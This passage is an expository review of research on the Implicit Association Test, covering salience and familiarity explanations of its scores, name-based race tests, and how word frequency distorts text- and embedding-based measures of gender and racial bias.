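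They also did the reverse, changing valence while keeping salience the same. Participants sorted the names of well-known people and invented names, along with positive and negative words. The well-known people were all popular for half the participants and all unpopular for the other half. Both groups were faster when the invented names shared a key with negative words, and the popularity of the well-known people made no detectable difference. The result for unpopular people matches the earlier result for insects.

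The result seems to contradict Americans' preference for obscure American presidents over famous Russian leaders. The category labels may explain the difference. Participants in the German experiment sorted names as known or unknown, so familiarity defined the categories. The Americans sorted names as American or Russian, and "Russian" may stand out to an American even when the names are well known.

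Other experiments that Rothermund and Wentura cite also suggest that labels matter more than individual stimuli. German participants who sorted photographs of Black and White people showed an IAT effect when the labels were "German" and "foreign", but not when the labels for the same photographs were "white" and "black". British participants associated "foreign" with negative words whether the famous people in the test were admired or hated.

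If so, the studies that controlled for familiarity with the names did not control for familiarity with the category, which matters more for salience.

Kinoshita and Peek-O'Leary applied the salience account to the race IAT in 2005. In their account, Black names stand out to participants who know White names better, and unpleasant words stand out too. These participants will respond faster when Black names and unpleasant words share a key, even if they like both groups equally. Familiarity therefore affects the score directly, whereas in the mere exposure explanation it does so by making people like the names more. The salience account would also explain why the students with the largest familiarity gaps in the 2000 study did not report liking White people more.

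The account does not easily explain the results for gender. Dasgupta and colleagues recall that the psychologist Steven Pinker asked whether the race effect arises because Black Americans are a marked category, one that people treat as a departure from the default. Women are a marked category too, but IATs don't show the same negative associations with women, so being marked is not enough to produce the effect. Rothermund and Wentura could answer that the effect depends on which category stands out in a particular test, but they would then have to measure this each time.

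### Dutch, Moroccan and Finnish names

Most race IATs compare participants' own group with one other group, which is usually both less familiar and a target of prejudice. In *Does the Name-Race Implicit Association Test measure racial prejudice?* (2011), Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues partly separated these factors by adding a second foreign group. They ran three IATs, which compared Dutch with Moroccan names, Dutch with Finnish names, and Moroccan with Finnish names. They chose Moroccan names as racially charged and Finnish names as racially neutral.

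The Dutch-Moroccan and Dutch-Finnish tests showed equivalent effects in favour of the Dutch names, and the Finnish-Moroccan test showed no effect. The table compares these results with the predictions of four simple explanations. Each cell names the group that participants should find easier to pair with pleasant words.

| Explanation | Dutch and Moroccan | Dutch and Finnish | Finnish and Moroccan |
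|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice against Moroccans only | Dutch | No effect | Finnish |
| Preference for one's own group | Dutch | Dutch, equally | No effect |
| The rarer a name, the worse it does | Dutch | Dutch, more strongly | Moroccan |
| Any foreign name stands out beside a Dutch one | Dutch | Dutch, equally | No effect |
| Observed | Dutch | Dutch, equally | No effect |

Prejudice against Moroccans alone doesn't explain the results, because it wouldn't produce an effect with Finnish names. Rarity alone doesn't explain them well either. The Netherlands has a large Moroccan minority and few Finns, so participants had probably encountered Moroccan names far more often than Finnish ones. If rarity were the only cause, the effect should have been largest for Finnish names.

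The design can't separate the two remaining explanations because they make the same predictions. Participants may have preferred their own group, or foreign names may have stood out beside Dutch ones. A test of rare Dutch names against well-known foreign ones would help only if the labels didn't also stand out, which was the problem with the Russian leaders.

The missing effect in the Finnish-Moroccan test is weaker evidence against prejudice than it looks. If an IAT effect is the difference between two groups' scores, the results of any two of the three tests determine the third. Dutch names might, for example, lead Moroccan names by 100 milliseconds, with 60 due to prejudice and 40 to unfamiliarity, and lead Finnish names by 100 milliseconds due entirely to unfamiliarity. The Finnish-Moroccan test would then show no effect, even though prejudice had produced most of the Dutch-Moroccan gap.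 This would require the two totals to be nearly equal by coincidence, so a general difference between Dutch and foreign names is the more likely explanation.

Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues concluded that racial prejudice does not cause the name-race effect. This is a reasonable interpretation of the Dutch results, but it is less clear that it holds for Black and White names in the United States, where the groups have a different history and Black Americans are not foreigners.

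They also analyzed the response times with a diffusion model, which is similar to the random walk models that Brendl and colleagues used. The two pairings differed in how fast participants gathered evidence, how much evidence they required before responding, and how long they took for steps other than the decision, such as pressing the key. So part of the IAT effect came from a change in caution, as Brendl and colleagues had argued ten years earlier.

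### The case for meaning

Greenwald, Nosek and two colleagues replied to the salience account in 2005 in *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Interpretation of the Implicit Association Test*. They accepted that salience can contribute to IAT effects but thought that the meaning of the categories matters more. Their main evidence was that IAT scores agree with other information about people's attitudes. For example, smokers score differently from non-smokers, and vegetarians from people who eat meat. IAT scores also correlate with the attitudes people report. After correction for measurement error, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for attitudes to age to 0.86 for the candidates in the 2000 US presidential election.

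Familiarity can hardly explain the election result, since voters on both sides had heard a great deal about both candidates. In *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Account of the Implicit Association Test*, Rothermund, Wentura and De Houwer answered that people with different attitudes see and notice different things, so different categories stand out to them. They had found that IATs with words and nonwords also correlated with self-reports, and that the correlations shrank or disappeared once they controlled for salience. But if a candidate stands out to voters because they dislike him, the IAT still measures their attitude, though less directly. It may not be a coincidence that the correlation was lowest for age, the topic of most of the salience experiments described above.

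Greenwald and colleagues also tried to override salience in the flower-insect IAT by showing 30 students either the flower names or the insect names in bright red and everything else in black. If the score depended on which names stood out, the advantage for pairing insects with unpleasant words should have been larger when the insects were red. The advantage was 384 milliseconds with red insects and 440 with red flowers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

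Rothermund and colleagues objected that participants could ignore the red because they didn't have to sort by colour, whereas in the yellow-green experiment they did. They added that insects already stand out strongly beside flowers. These are fair points, but they narrow the salience account. If a bright red font can't change an IAT effect, salience probably has most influence when the categories have little meaning. Greenwald and colleagues suggested much the same, which would explain why salience had such clear effects with nonwords and colours.

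The dispute was partly about what "association" means. Greenwald and colleagues used the word for any relation between two categories, including a shared feature. Rothermund and Wentura meant a link in memory through which thinking of one thing brings the other to mind. Under the broader definition, old names and nonwords might count as associated because both are unfamiliar. Kinoshita and Peek-O'Leary complained that without a theory, "association can be defined only post hoc, by the data", in which case no IAT result could count against the claim that the test measures associations.

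### Recoding and association in the same score

The exchange did not settle how much salience contributes to a given score. Researchers can estimate this with the ReAL model, which separates three processes in IAT responses: recoding, associations and accuracy. Recoding means simplifying the task by reducing four categories to two, based on salience or another shared feature. The model treats each key press as the end of a path through a probability tree, and researchers estimate the branch probabilities from responses in different parts of the test.

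In *The Insect-Nonword IAT Revisited*, Meissner and Rothermund applied the model to data from an IAT like the one that had started the debate. They found that insects still activated negative associations, but recoding worked in the opposite direction and was strong enough to reverse the score.

That is a good reason not to choose between the two accounts. It also means that even the sign of an IAT effect can fail to match what people like, at least when one category is completely unfamiliar. Less familiar names should cause a milder version of the problem. The estimates depend on the model being right, however, and Calanchini, Meissner and Klauer note in *The role of recoding in implicit social cognition* that before their study, researchers had validated the model only on a modified version of the IAT.

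Later researchers looked for a simpler mechanism behind both salience and familiarity. In *Processing fluency as a predictor of salience asymmetries*, Chang and Mitchell proposed that how easily people process the stimuli predicts salience effects in the IAT better than visual search does. *Discriminating between the Effects of Valence and Salience* develops this idea over six experiments and tests a "split IAT" to separate the effects of salience and valence. If ease of sorting explains these effects, a rare name is a problem mainly when participants hesitate over which group it belongs to, and researchers can measure that hesitation directly.

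### Choosing and checking stimuli

In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and 20 colleagues (2021) recommend that all four categories in a test be familiar to participants. They cite the nonword experiments as the first demonstration of what happens when a category is unfamiliar. Researchers can still use invented groups if they teach participants about them beforehand.

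The rule for individual stimuli is looser, in that a name need not be very familiar as long as people can easily tell which category it belongs to. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues warn that if the stimuli for only one group are hard to sort, participants may wrongly appear to dislike that group. They advise first testing the stimuli on people like the intended participants, who should sort each one in about 600 to 800 milliseconds on average, with fewer than 10% errors.

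They see no need to select words by frequency, as long as the words' features do not differ systematically between the two categories. Their example of a violation is a test with short words for one category and long words for the other. A race IAT with common White names and rare Black names would seem to break the same rule. The time limit alone wouldn't rule out such a test, because participants could sort the White names in 620 milliseconds and the Black names in 780, both within the limit.

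Hogenboom, Schulz and van Maanen (2023), in *Implicit association tests*, checked how well the limits work in practice. They used data from 15 IATs on the Project Implicit website, with 81,789 participants from the United States aged 18 to 25. For each test they drew 10,000 random samples of 100 people and recorded whether each stimulus met both limits in each sample. They called a stimulus reliably valid if it passed in at least 95% of the samples, and reliably invalid if it passed in at most 5%.

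Only 5.85% of the stimuli were reliably valid. For 78.44%, passing depended on which 100 people were in the sample. The remaining 16% or so nearly always failed. Pictures did best overall, though stimuli of the same type varied widely. Many words used in more than one IAT passed in one and failed in another.

Hogenboom and colleagues allow that these figures could mean either that most of the stimuli are poor or that the limits are too strict. Chance also affects which names pass. If people missort a name 8% of the time and each of 100 participants sees it once, more than a quarter of samples will show an error rate of 10% or higher. The name would need a true error rate of about 5% to pass the error limit in 95% of samples. A small pilot study can identify a name that nobody recognises, but it can't reliably classify names near the limit.

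## Human association scores and how often things are met together

IAT scores could depend on how often people encounter two things together, as well as on how familiar they are with single names. For example, hearing a name often may not make people like it more if they hear it only in bad news. Nobody can count everything a person has read and heard, so researchers have mostly counted how often words appear together in large bodies of text and compared the counts with IAT results.

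### Word counts and the results of 16 tests

Lynott, Kansal and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling the IAT*, did this for 16 IATs with a total of 1,825 participants. The tests all used words instead of pictures, and their topics included flowers and insects, race, gender, obesity, alcohol and doping in sport. The text came from Web 1T, a collection of short word sequences from more than a trillion words of web pages that Google indexed in 2006.

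For each test, the researchers counted how often each category word occurred close to each attribute word, in either order and with up to three words in between. They added up the counts for the pairings that fit the expected association and divided the total by the total for the opposite pairings. For flowers and insects, the calculation is

text score = (flower with pleasant + insect with unpleasant) / (flower with unpleasant + insect with pleasant)

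They then fitted a line that predicts each test's average effect size from its text score. The text scores accounted for 61% of the variation between the tests, a correlation of about 0.78 (a later paper by the group gives 0.79).

This formula doesn't correct for how common each word is. Suppose that "flower" is four times as common as "insect", that pleasant words are three times as common as unpleasant ones, and that all of them occur independently. For every time "insect" appears near an unpleasant word, it appears near pleasant words three times, and "flower" appears near unpleasant words four times and near pleasant words 12 times. The text score is 13/7, or almost 1.9, even though "flower" is no more associated with pleasant words than "insect" is. Because pleasant words tend to be more common than unpleasant ones, the formula favours whichever category has the more common name.

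The researchers also tried a version with the logarithms of the counts, which accounted for 60% of the variation. If they took the logarithm for each pair of words before adding, term frequency cancels out in the example, because log 12 + log 1 equals log 4 + log 3. It is unclear from the paper whether they took the logarithms before or after adding. Still, the two versions agree closely, which is some reason to think that term frequency did not produce the whole correlation.

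With only sixteen tests, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about 0.47 to 0.92. This formula treats the tests as independent, but three were about obesity and three about gender. Counting each of the nine topics as one independent case widens the interval to about 0.25 to 0.95. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is very uncertain.

The correlation also provides little information about individual people, because it is based on each test's average effect. The tests with large average effects were the ones whose topics people write about one-sidedly on web pages. Most people prefer flowers to insects and write accordingly, so text and test results would agree even if nobody had ever learned an attitude from reading.

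Lynott and colleagues nevertheless suggested that the IAT may reflect shallow links between words rather than deeply held attitudes. They pointed to research in which people under time pressure relied on which words usually go together. For instance, someone can agree that an apple can be green without really thinking about apples. They also cited an experiment in which participants who held a pen between their lips, to interfere with facial expressions of emotion, showed the same IAT bias as other participants. This fits a process that doesn't involve feelings, but one null result is weak evidence. They acknowledged that biased language might cause people's biases, result from them, or do both.

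### Readers of two newspapers

Comparing people who take the same test but read different things comes closer to the question of cause. In *Are You What You Read?*, Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019) compared readers of two British newspapers, the Daily Mail (usually critical of immigration) and the Guardian (usually favourable to it). They predicted that Daily Mail readers would show stronger negative associations with immigration in an IAT, and registered their plan before collecting data.

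The researchers chose the stimuli by searching each newspaper's website for documents that contained both an immigration word, such as "migrant", and an attribute word, such as "skilled" or "burden". In the final set, immigration words appeared with negative words more often in the Daily Mail and with positive words more often in the Guardian. Archive size can't explain this pattern, because a larger archive would raise both counts. But the pattern could arise partly because the Daily Mail uses negative words such as "filth" and "invasion" more often on every subject.

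After exclusions, 76 Daily Mail readers and 84 Guardian readers remained. The researchers scored each person with D, the difference in response time between the two pairings divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times. The average was 0.91 for Daily Mail readers and 0.79 for Guardian readers. This difference, equal to 0.31 standard deviations between people, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in the main test (p = 0.062). The abstract reports the difference as a finding, which is too strong.

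They had also registered a prediction that the effect might be larger for people who relied more on one of the papers. Among those who read their paper at least once a week, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations (p = 0.013). Among the 58 who did so and never read the other paper, it was 0.55 (p = 0.044). This is consistent with the papers' language affecting readers, but people with strong views on immigration may also be more likely to read only the paper that shares their views.

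The readers' stated views on whether immigration levels were too high differed by 1.04 standard deviations, over three times the gap in their IAT scores. The Guardian readers' average IAT score of 0.79 is a strong effect by the usual standards, even though their paper uses more favourable language. A newspaper is a small part of what anyone reads and hears, so the language account doesn't predict a large difference. The study agrees with the 2012 result in direction but adds only weak support. Lynott and colleagues estimated that a reliable test of an effect this small would need at least 352 participants.

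### Predictions from word embeddings

Counts of neighbouring words miss associations between words that rarely appear together but occur in similar contexts. Embeddings can capture these associations. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, used embeddings to predict average scores on 95 IATs from Project Implicit, with about 200,000 complete responses. The topics included dogs and cats, astrology and science, and Pepsi and Coke. The embeddings came from a version of Word2Vec trained on news articles. Word2Vec is a small neural network that learns from the words that occur near each other.

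The embedding association test accounted for 13% of the variation between the IATs (a correlation of 0.36), less than half the figure from 2012. Bhatia and Walasek improved on this by using people's valence ratings of 13,915 words, which other researchers had collected. They fitted a model that predicts a word's rating from its embedding, then used it to estimate the valence of the two categories in each IAT. The difference between these estimates accounted for 26% of the variation. Because the ratings record what people like, the 26% does not measure what text alone can predict.

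For IATs with words as stimuli, the figure was 55%, close to the 2012 result, which also came from tests with words. For IATs with pictures, it was only 12%. The picture tests were harder to translate into text, so this gap may not mean that the IAT measures links between words. For example, "Coke" can also mean a drug or a fuel, and the phrase "old people" is rare. When the researchers added words that participants had come up with for the picture tests, the overall figure rose from 26% to 32%.

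Neither method corrects for term frequency, which can be a serious problem with embeddings. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) found that an embedding test predicted anti-Black bias across regions only because it picked up how rare Black names were in each region's social media posts.

Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, took word frequency into account when predicting the average response time for pairs of words in a single IAT about men, women, careers and family. Their data came from 802,070 people who had taken the test. Their baseline prediction used word frequency, word length and the participants' country. They then checked whether adding a language model's measure of association improved the prediction, and did this for 675 variants of 25 models.

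Simple counts of neighbouring words did worst. Only 13% of these variants improved the prediction by all of the study's criteria in both halves of the data, compared with 29% for word2vec-type models and 50% for large language models. None of the 12 variants that used the PMI of neighbouring words met all the criteria in both halves. In this test, direct co-occurrence therefore added little to a baseline that included word frequency. The counts came from text collections of 100 million to 2 billion words, far smaller than Web 1T, which makes the PMI values less reliable.

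The large language models, from Meta and Mistral AI, gave some of the highest correlations with response times, up to 0.66. But the correlations were consistently in the wrong direction, with people responding faster to words that were further apart in the model. Porshnev and colleagues noticed that these models separate personal names from ordinary nouns much more sharply than older models do. People also sort names faster, so the correlations may partly reflect the difference between names and nouns rather than gender. Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues (2026) later analysed 4.7 million individual responses in *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge* and found that older models such as word2vec generally predicted behaviour better than large language models.

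### Two groups that behave equally well

In the laboratory, researchers can control which things participants see together. Olson and Fazio (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, showed people several hundred words and images, pairing some unfamiliar items with pleasant things and others with unpleasant ones. Participants later preferred the items paired with pleasant things, both on an implicit measure and when asked directly. Co-occurrence can therefore cause both implicit and explicit attitudes.

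It is less clear whether people respond to the number of pairings or to the proportion. Psychologists have studied this through illusory correlation, the impression that two things go together when they don't. In the usual experiment, participants read about the good and bad behaviour of two invented groups. They read twice as much about one group (the majority) as about the other (the minority), but the proportion of good behaviour is the same in both. If most of the behaviour is good, participants tend to think better of the majority.

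In *Creating distinct implicit and explicit attitudes with an illusory correlation paradigm*, Ratliff and Nosek (2010) added an IAT to this design. Participants said they preferred the majority, but the IAT showed no preference. In other conditions, where one group really did behave better, the IAT agreed with the stated attitudes, so it could detect what participants had learned about the groups. Ratliff and Nosek concluded that implicit attitudes reflect how group and behaviour are actually related, while stated attitudes reflect how people interpret that relationship.

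*Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology* (Carraro, Negri and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite with 123 students in Padua. Group A had 18 good and 8 bad behaviours, and Group B had 9 good and 4 bad. The IAT showed a very large preference for Group A, with an average D of 1.01. But Group A was always larger, and people may find it easier to pair "A" than "B" with good words regardless of group size.

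Both studies used mostly good behaviour in the equal-proportion condition, so their results could not distinguish an illusory correlation from mere exposure, a liking for the group that participants had met more often. In *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues separated the two by showing half the participants mostly bad behaviour. An illusory correlation should then favour the minority, whereas mere exposure should still favour the majority. Participants read 24 statements about the majority and 12 about the minority. The table shows which group each way of counting would favour and what the researchers found in the two experiments that used an IAT, with 1,535 and 1,432 participants.

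| | Two thirds good behaviour | Two thirds bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about the majority | 16 good, 8 bad | 8 good, 16 bad |
| Statements about the minority | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 8 bad |
| PMI of group and behaviour | Neither | Neither |
| Raw counts, with the 2012 formula | Majority (20/16) | Minority (16/20) |
| How often the group appears | Majority | Majority |
| Stated attitudes, observed | Majority | Minority, but significant in only one experiment |
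| IAT, observed | Majority | Majority |

Stated attitudes followed the raw counts, but IAT scores followed only the frequency of the group. The effects on IAT scores were 0.30 and 0.34 standard deviations, about twice the effect of repeated exposure to nonsense words in similar tests.

But the IAT results were not entirely consistent. In the second experiment, participants who had rated the groups before taking the IAT showed a preference for the majority only when most of the behaviour was good. Van Dessel and colleagues suggest that people form an illusory correlation when asked for their opinion, because they have to guess which group did what, and that this guess can affect their IAT scores. Two further experiments with other implicit measures found neither an illusory correlation nor a preference for the majority, but those measures were too unreliable to show much.

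These experiments used 36 sentences that participants read in a few minutes, so their results may not apply to associations that people build up over years. But they show that a group can score better in the IAT just by appearing more often, even when most of what people read about it is bad.

### Shared language or personal attitudes

The agreement between associations in text and IAT scores has two possible explanations. People may absorb associations from the language around them, and the IAT may measure those associations even in people who disagree with them. Or the IAT may measure people's own attitudes, which also show up in what they write. For people whose attitudes differ from the associations in the language around them, the first explanation predicts IAT scores closer to the language, and the second predicts scores closer to their attitudes.

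Personal attitudes seem to influence IAT scores. If the test measured only shared language, differences in scores between speakers of the same language should have little to do with what each of them likes. *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation* (Nosek) compared implicit and stated preferences for 57 pairs of things and found an average correlation of 0.36, with a significant positive correlation for 52 of the pairs. *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test* (Karpinski and Hilton, 2001) found no correlation in three studies, but Nosek's result is stronger evidence because it comes from a large sample and many topics. Still, a correlation of 0.36 leaves plenty of room for other influences.

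Bhatia and Walasek argue that language tracks implicit attitudes and not stated ones. In their data, though, average stated preferences accounted for 24% of the variation between IATs, almost as much as the 26% for their text-based model. The two together accounted for 41%, so the text contains information about IAT scores that stated preferences lack. The text-based model worked better for topics on which participants felt cultural pressure to think a certain way. This is consistent with either explanation, that people have absorbed a norm they don't share or that they hide an attitude they hold.

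Some results do favour the language explanation. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, participants learned the actual professions of a particular man and woman. The participants' stated beliefs then followed these facts, but their implicit beliefs still followed which professions are usual for men and women. Lynott and colleagues cite an experiment in which Arab Israelis showed weaker pro-Arab associations on an IAT in Hebrew than on one in Arabic. Their attitudes had presumably not changed, although each language may have brought different experiences to mind.

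Randomly assigning people to read different texts would provide the most direct evidence. Lynott and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which emotional news stories about foreigners as criminals briefly strengthened the association between foreigners and crime, while unemotional ones had no effect. If both versions paired foreigners with crime equally often, co-occurrence alone was not enough to strengthen the association.

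A better test would run for several weeks and mention a group equally often in every version of the text, varying only how often unpleasant words appear with it. It would need a topic on which people have little reason to hide their opinions. If IAT scores changed but stated attitudes did not, that would support the language explanation. If both changed, and mainly among readers who believed the text, the IAT would more likely be measuring attitudes.

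## Gender bias scores from text with its words shuffled

Embeddings predict some of the differences between IAT results, but they may do so partly through word frequency. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers can train embeddings on text that contains no associations between words. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, made such a text by shuffling the roughly 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. "Nurse" occurs as often in the shuffled text as in the original, but its neighbours are a random sample of all the other words. If "nurse" still scores as leaning towards women, the cause can only be frequency or chance.

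They trained two common kinds of embedding on this text, GloVe and skip-gram. Skip-gram is the version of word2vec that learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word itself. They then gave each of about 222,000 words a gender score, its mean cosine similarity with eight female words (such as "she", "woman" and "sister") minus its mean cosine similarity with eight male words. A positive score means the word leans female. They repeated this for five different shuffles and averaged the scores, which removes much of the chance variation.

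Shuffling doesn't change how often the 16 gender words occur. The male words appear 24.8 million times and the female words 8.4 million times, mostly because "he" and "his" are so common.

### Frequent words score as male

In the original Wikipedia text, more frequent words tended to have more male gender scores with GloVe, and frequent words leaned male with skip-gram. After the words were shuffled, the average score still became more male as frequency increased with both methods, so frequent words occurring in more male contexts cannot be the whole explanation. For words with about 10,000 or more occurrences, the male lean was large compared with the spread of scores among words of similar frequency. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with skip-gram.

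These effect sizes don't apply to real text. Averaging five shuffles narrows the spread of scores, which makes a consistent lean look larger by comparison. In real text, the meanings of words widen the spread. The experiment therefore can't show how much of an ordinary gender score comes from frequency.

The problem extends beyond gender words. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) drew 500 random pairs of words for each combination of frequencies and calculated their average cosine. In shuffled text, every combination should give the same average. Instead, the average was high for pairs of frequent words and lower for other combinations. This happened with skip-gram, GloVe and fastText, a relative of skip-gram that also learns from parts of words. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings the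 researchers tried.

### How frequency gets into an embedding

Skip-gram gives each word w two vectors, u_w for when it is the word in focus and v_w for when it is a neighbour. For every real pair of neighbours, it draws a few random words and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, set out what perfect training would achieve:

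P(w′ | w) = k × q(w′) × exp(u_w · v_w′)

Here P(w′ | w) is the share of w's neighbours that are the word w′, k is the number of random words drawn for each real pair, and q(w′) is the probability of drawing w′ at random. The dot product u_w · v_w′ grows as the directions of the two vectors get closer.

In shuffled text, w′ makes up the same share of every word's neighbours, so its dot product should also be the same with every word. The simplest solution is for all words to have the same vector u. Every cosine would then be 1 and every gender score zero. With unlimited text and perfect training, there would be no bias. It arises because words stay at different distances from this shared vector, depending on their frequency:

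1. Every word starts with a random vector, and training changes it only when the word is in focus. A word with a million occurrences gets 10,000 times as many updates as a word with 100.
2. The neighbours of a frequent word are a good sample of the whole text, so the updates move all frequent words in much the same direction. They end up close to the shared vector and to each other.
3. A word with 100 occurrences has at most 2,000 neighbours if the model looks ten words to each side. These cover less than 1% of the vocabulary, and chance decides which ones they are, so they move the word in a direction of its own.
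4. A word's distance from the shared vector now reflects its frequency. The male words are more frequent on the whole, so frequent words lie closer to them than to the female words.

The word "hers" may matter a lot in the last step, because it occurs only 5,706 times, about a twentieth as often as the rarest male word, but counts as much as "she" in the gender score.

The account fits what Valentini and colleagues saw in the skip-gram embeddings after each pass through the shuffled text. After the first pass, the vectors of rare words had probably moved very little. By the last pass, the vectors differed mainly by word frequency, and those of rare words were more spread out.

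It also fits a result by Karkada and colleagues, used in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), that word embeddings learn the strongest patterns in a table of values close to the PMI of each pair of words. Shuffling makes the true PMI of every pair zero, so any remaining patterns come from chance, which affects rare words more than frequent ones.

GloVe learns from counts of how often two words occur near each other. In the shuffled Wikipedia, two words with 100 occurrences each have only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of doing so. GloVe skips the pairs that never do, so it learns only from those that do, and their counts are thousands of times higher than chance predicts. This may be why GloVe gave fairly high cosines to words of similar frequency, even in the original Wikipedia. It may also be why rare words are closer to the female words, which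 are rarer than the male words.

Large language models have a similar tendency in their input embeddings, the vectors with which they begin processing each word. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tracked these embeddings during the training of two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. The embeddings of frequent words converged early, while those of rare words kept traces of their random starting values. Embeddings of words with similar frequency ranks also moved closer together throughout training.

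The effect varies between models. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) examined BERT, a language model whose embedding of a word changes with the sentence. It found that BERT's cosines underestimated the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments. A correction that works for GloVe could therefore increase the error in BERT.

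### Making "he" rarer

Valentini and colleagues also changed the frequency of "he" in real text without changing its typical contexts. They deleted random sentences containing the word until its frequency fell from almost 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000, while "she" stayed above 3 million. They then retrained the embeddings and scored about 4,400 words by their cosine with "she" minus their cosine with "he".

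With GloVe, as "he" became rarer, frequent words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he". Once "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle" and "art" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". With fastText, every word leaned female when "he" was rare. With skip-gram, only the scores of frequent words changed much. Scores comparing "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor" changed in much the same way.

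At the lowest setting, "she" was more than 300 times as common as "he", whereas in the original Wikipedia "he" is only about three times as common as "she". Most gender tests therefore shouldn't have errors this large. Gaps of a hundredfold or more are much more likely between common and rare first names, so tests of racial bias may be at greater risk of such errors.

The researchers suggest choosing word groups with similar average frequencies, or duplicating sentences until the two groups are equally common. Both methods are harder when each group contains several words.

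### A measure based on PMI

A different remedy is to do without embeddings. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure the bias of a word x by comparing its PMI with a set of female words A and a set of male words B:

bias(x) = PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log( P(x | A) / P(x | B) )

P(x | A) is x's share of all the words near female words. The overall frequency of x appears in both PMI terms, so it cancels out. In the Wikipedia text, "nurse" scored 1.32, so its share was 3.7 times as large near female words as near male ones.

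Suppose a shuffled text has a million words near female words and three million near male words, and one word in every thousand is x. Then x will appear about 1,000 times near female words and 3,000 times near male words. The raw counts make x look male, but its share is 0.1% in both places, so its score is log 1, or zero. If x were ten times as common, both shares would be 1% and the score would still be zero. Deleting nine tenths of the sentences with male words wouldn't change the score either.

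In the shuffled Wikipedia, this score showed no clear dependence on frequency, but Valentini and colleagues found that it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. They suggest that bias measures reflect the difference in how often male and female words occur. With rare words, chance could produce such an effect. If a word is expected to appear once on average near female words and three times near male ones, it will never appear near female words 37% of the time, and never near male words only 5% of the time. The researchers replace these zeros with a very small number, which produces an extreme score, more often on the male side. This doesn't explain the lean among frequent words.

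Like PMI, the score is noisy for rare words. Its standard error is roughly the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the number of times x appears near female and male words. With counts of 4 and 12, the 95% range is a factor of three either way, so a word with no bias could look three times as common near one gender as near the other. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) provides a similar range for GloVe scores, which lets researchers keep rare surnames in a test. These ranges account for random error but not for a distortion that pushes every estimate the same way.

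Another drawback is that the PMI measure, unlike embeddings, misses links between words that share contexts but never appear near each other, so it needs longer lists of synonyms. PMI was still almost as accurate as embeddings in the tests by Valentini and colleagues. Across occupations, gender scores correlated with the actual share of women at 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. These correlations also show that embedding scores contain real information about gender despite the distortion.

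### Black names and regional bias

*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* uses such scores to measure regional bias against Black Americans. Van Loon and colleagues collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample drawn equally from all the areas, then made a copy for each area and trained it further on 500,000 tweets from that area. They ran the embedding association test on each copy, using Black and White names and pleasant and unpleasant words. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results.

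The study compared each area's score with its average race IAT result, people's stated feelings and three other measures. The table gives the standardised coefficient for each measure. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

| Measure | No controls | Relative frequency of Black names | Black share of population | Standard controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average IAT score | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
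| Stated preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Without controls, all five correlations were significant, but three had the wrong sign. For example, areas whose tweets seemed more anti-Black had less racial resentment. After the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, none of the coefficients was significant.

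Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings place frequent words near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in tweets, so the test gives a more anti-Black score regardless of what people write about Black people.

The data don't rule out a weak real link. With 214 areas, the 95% interval around the coefficient of 0.06 extends at least 0.13 on each side. People in areas with few Black residents may also be more prejudiced because they have less contact with Black people, in which case controlling for name frequency removes part of a real relationship. Even so, the researchers learned little about prejudice from the embeddings that they couldn't have learned by counting names. Van Loon and colleagues didn't shuffle the tweets, which would have tested their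 explanation more directly, but the Wikipedia experiments show that frequency can have this kind of effect.

### A male default or an error of measurement

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) also found in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* that frequent words lean male, but they treat this as a bias in the text. They used published GloVe and fastText embeddings, trained on 840 billion and 600 billion words from the web, and the same 16 gender words as the shuffling experiment. The table shows how many words leaned male.

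| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

They conclude that online English has a masculine default, meaning that its content is mostly about men. In their view, frequency matters in its own right, because people tend to think names they have seen more often are more famous and to like things more after repeated exposure. They add that frequent words have the most influence on systems that use the embeddings.

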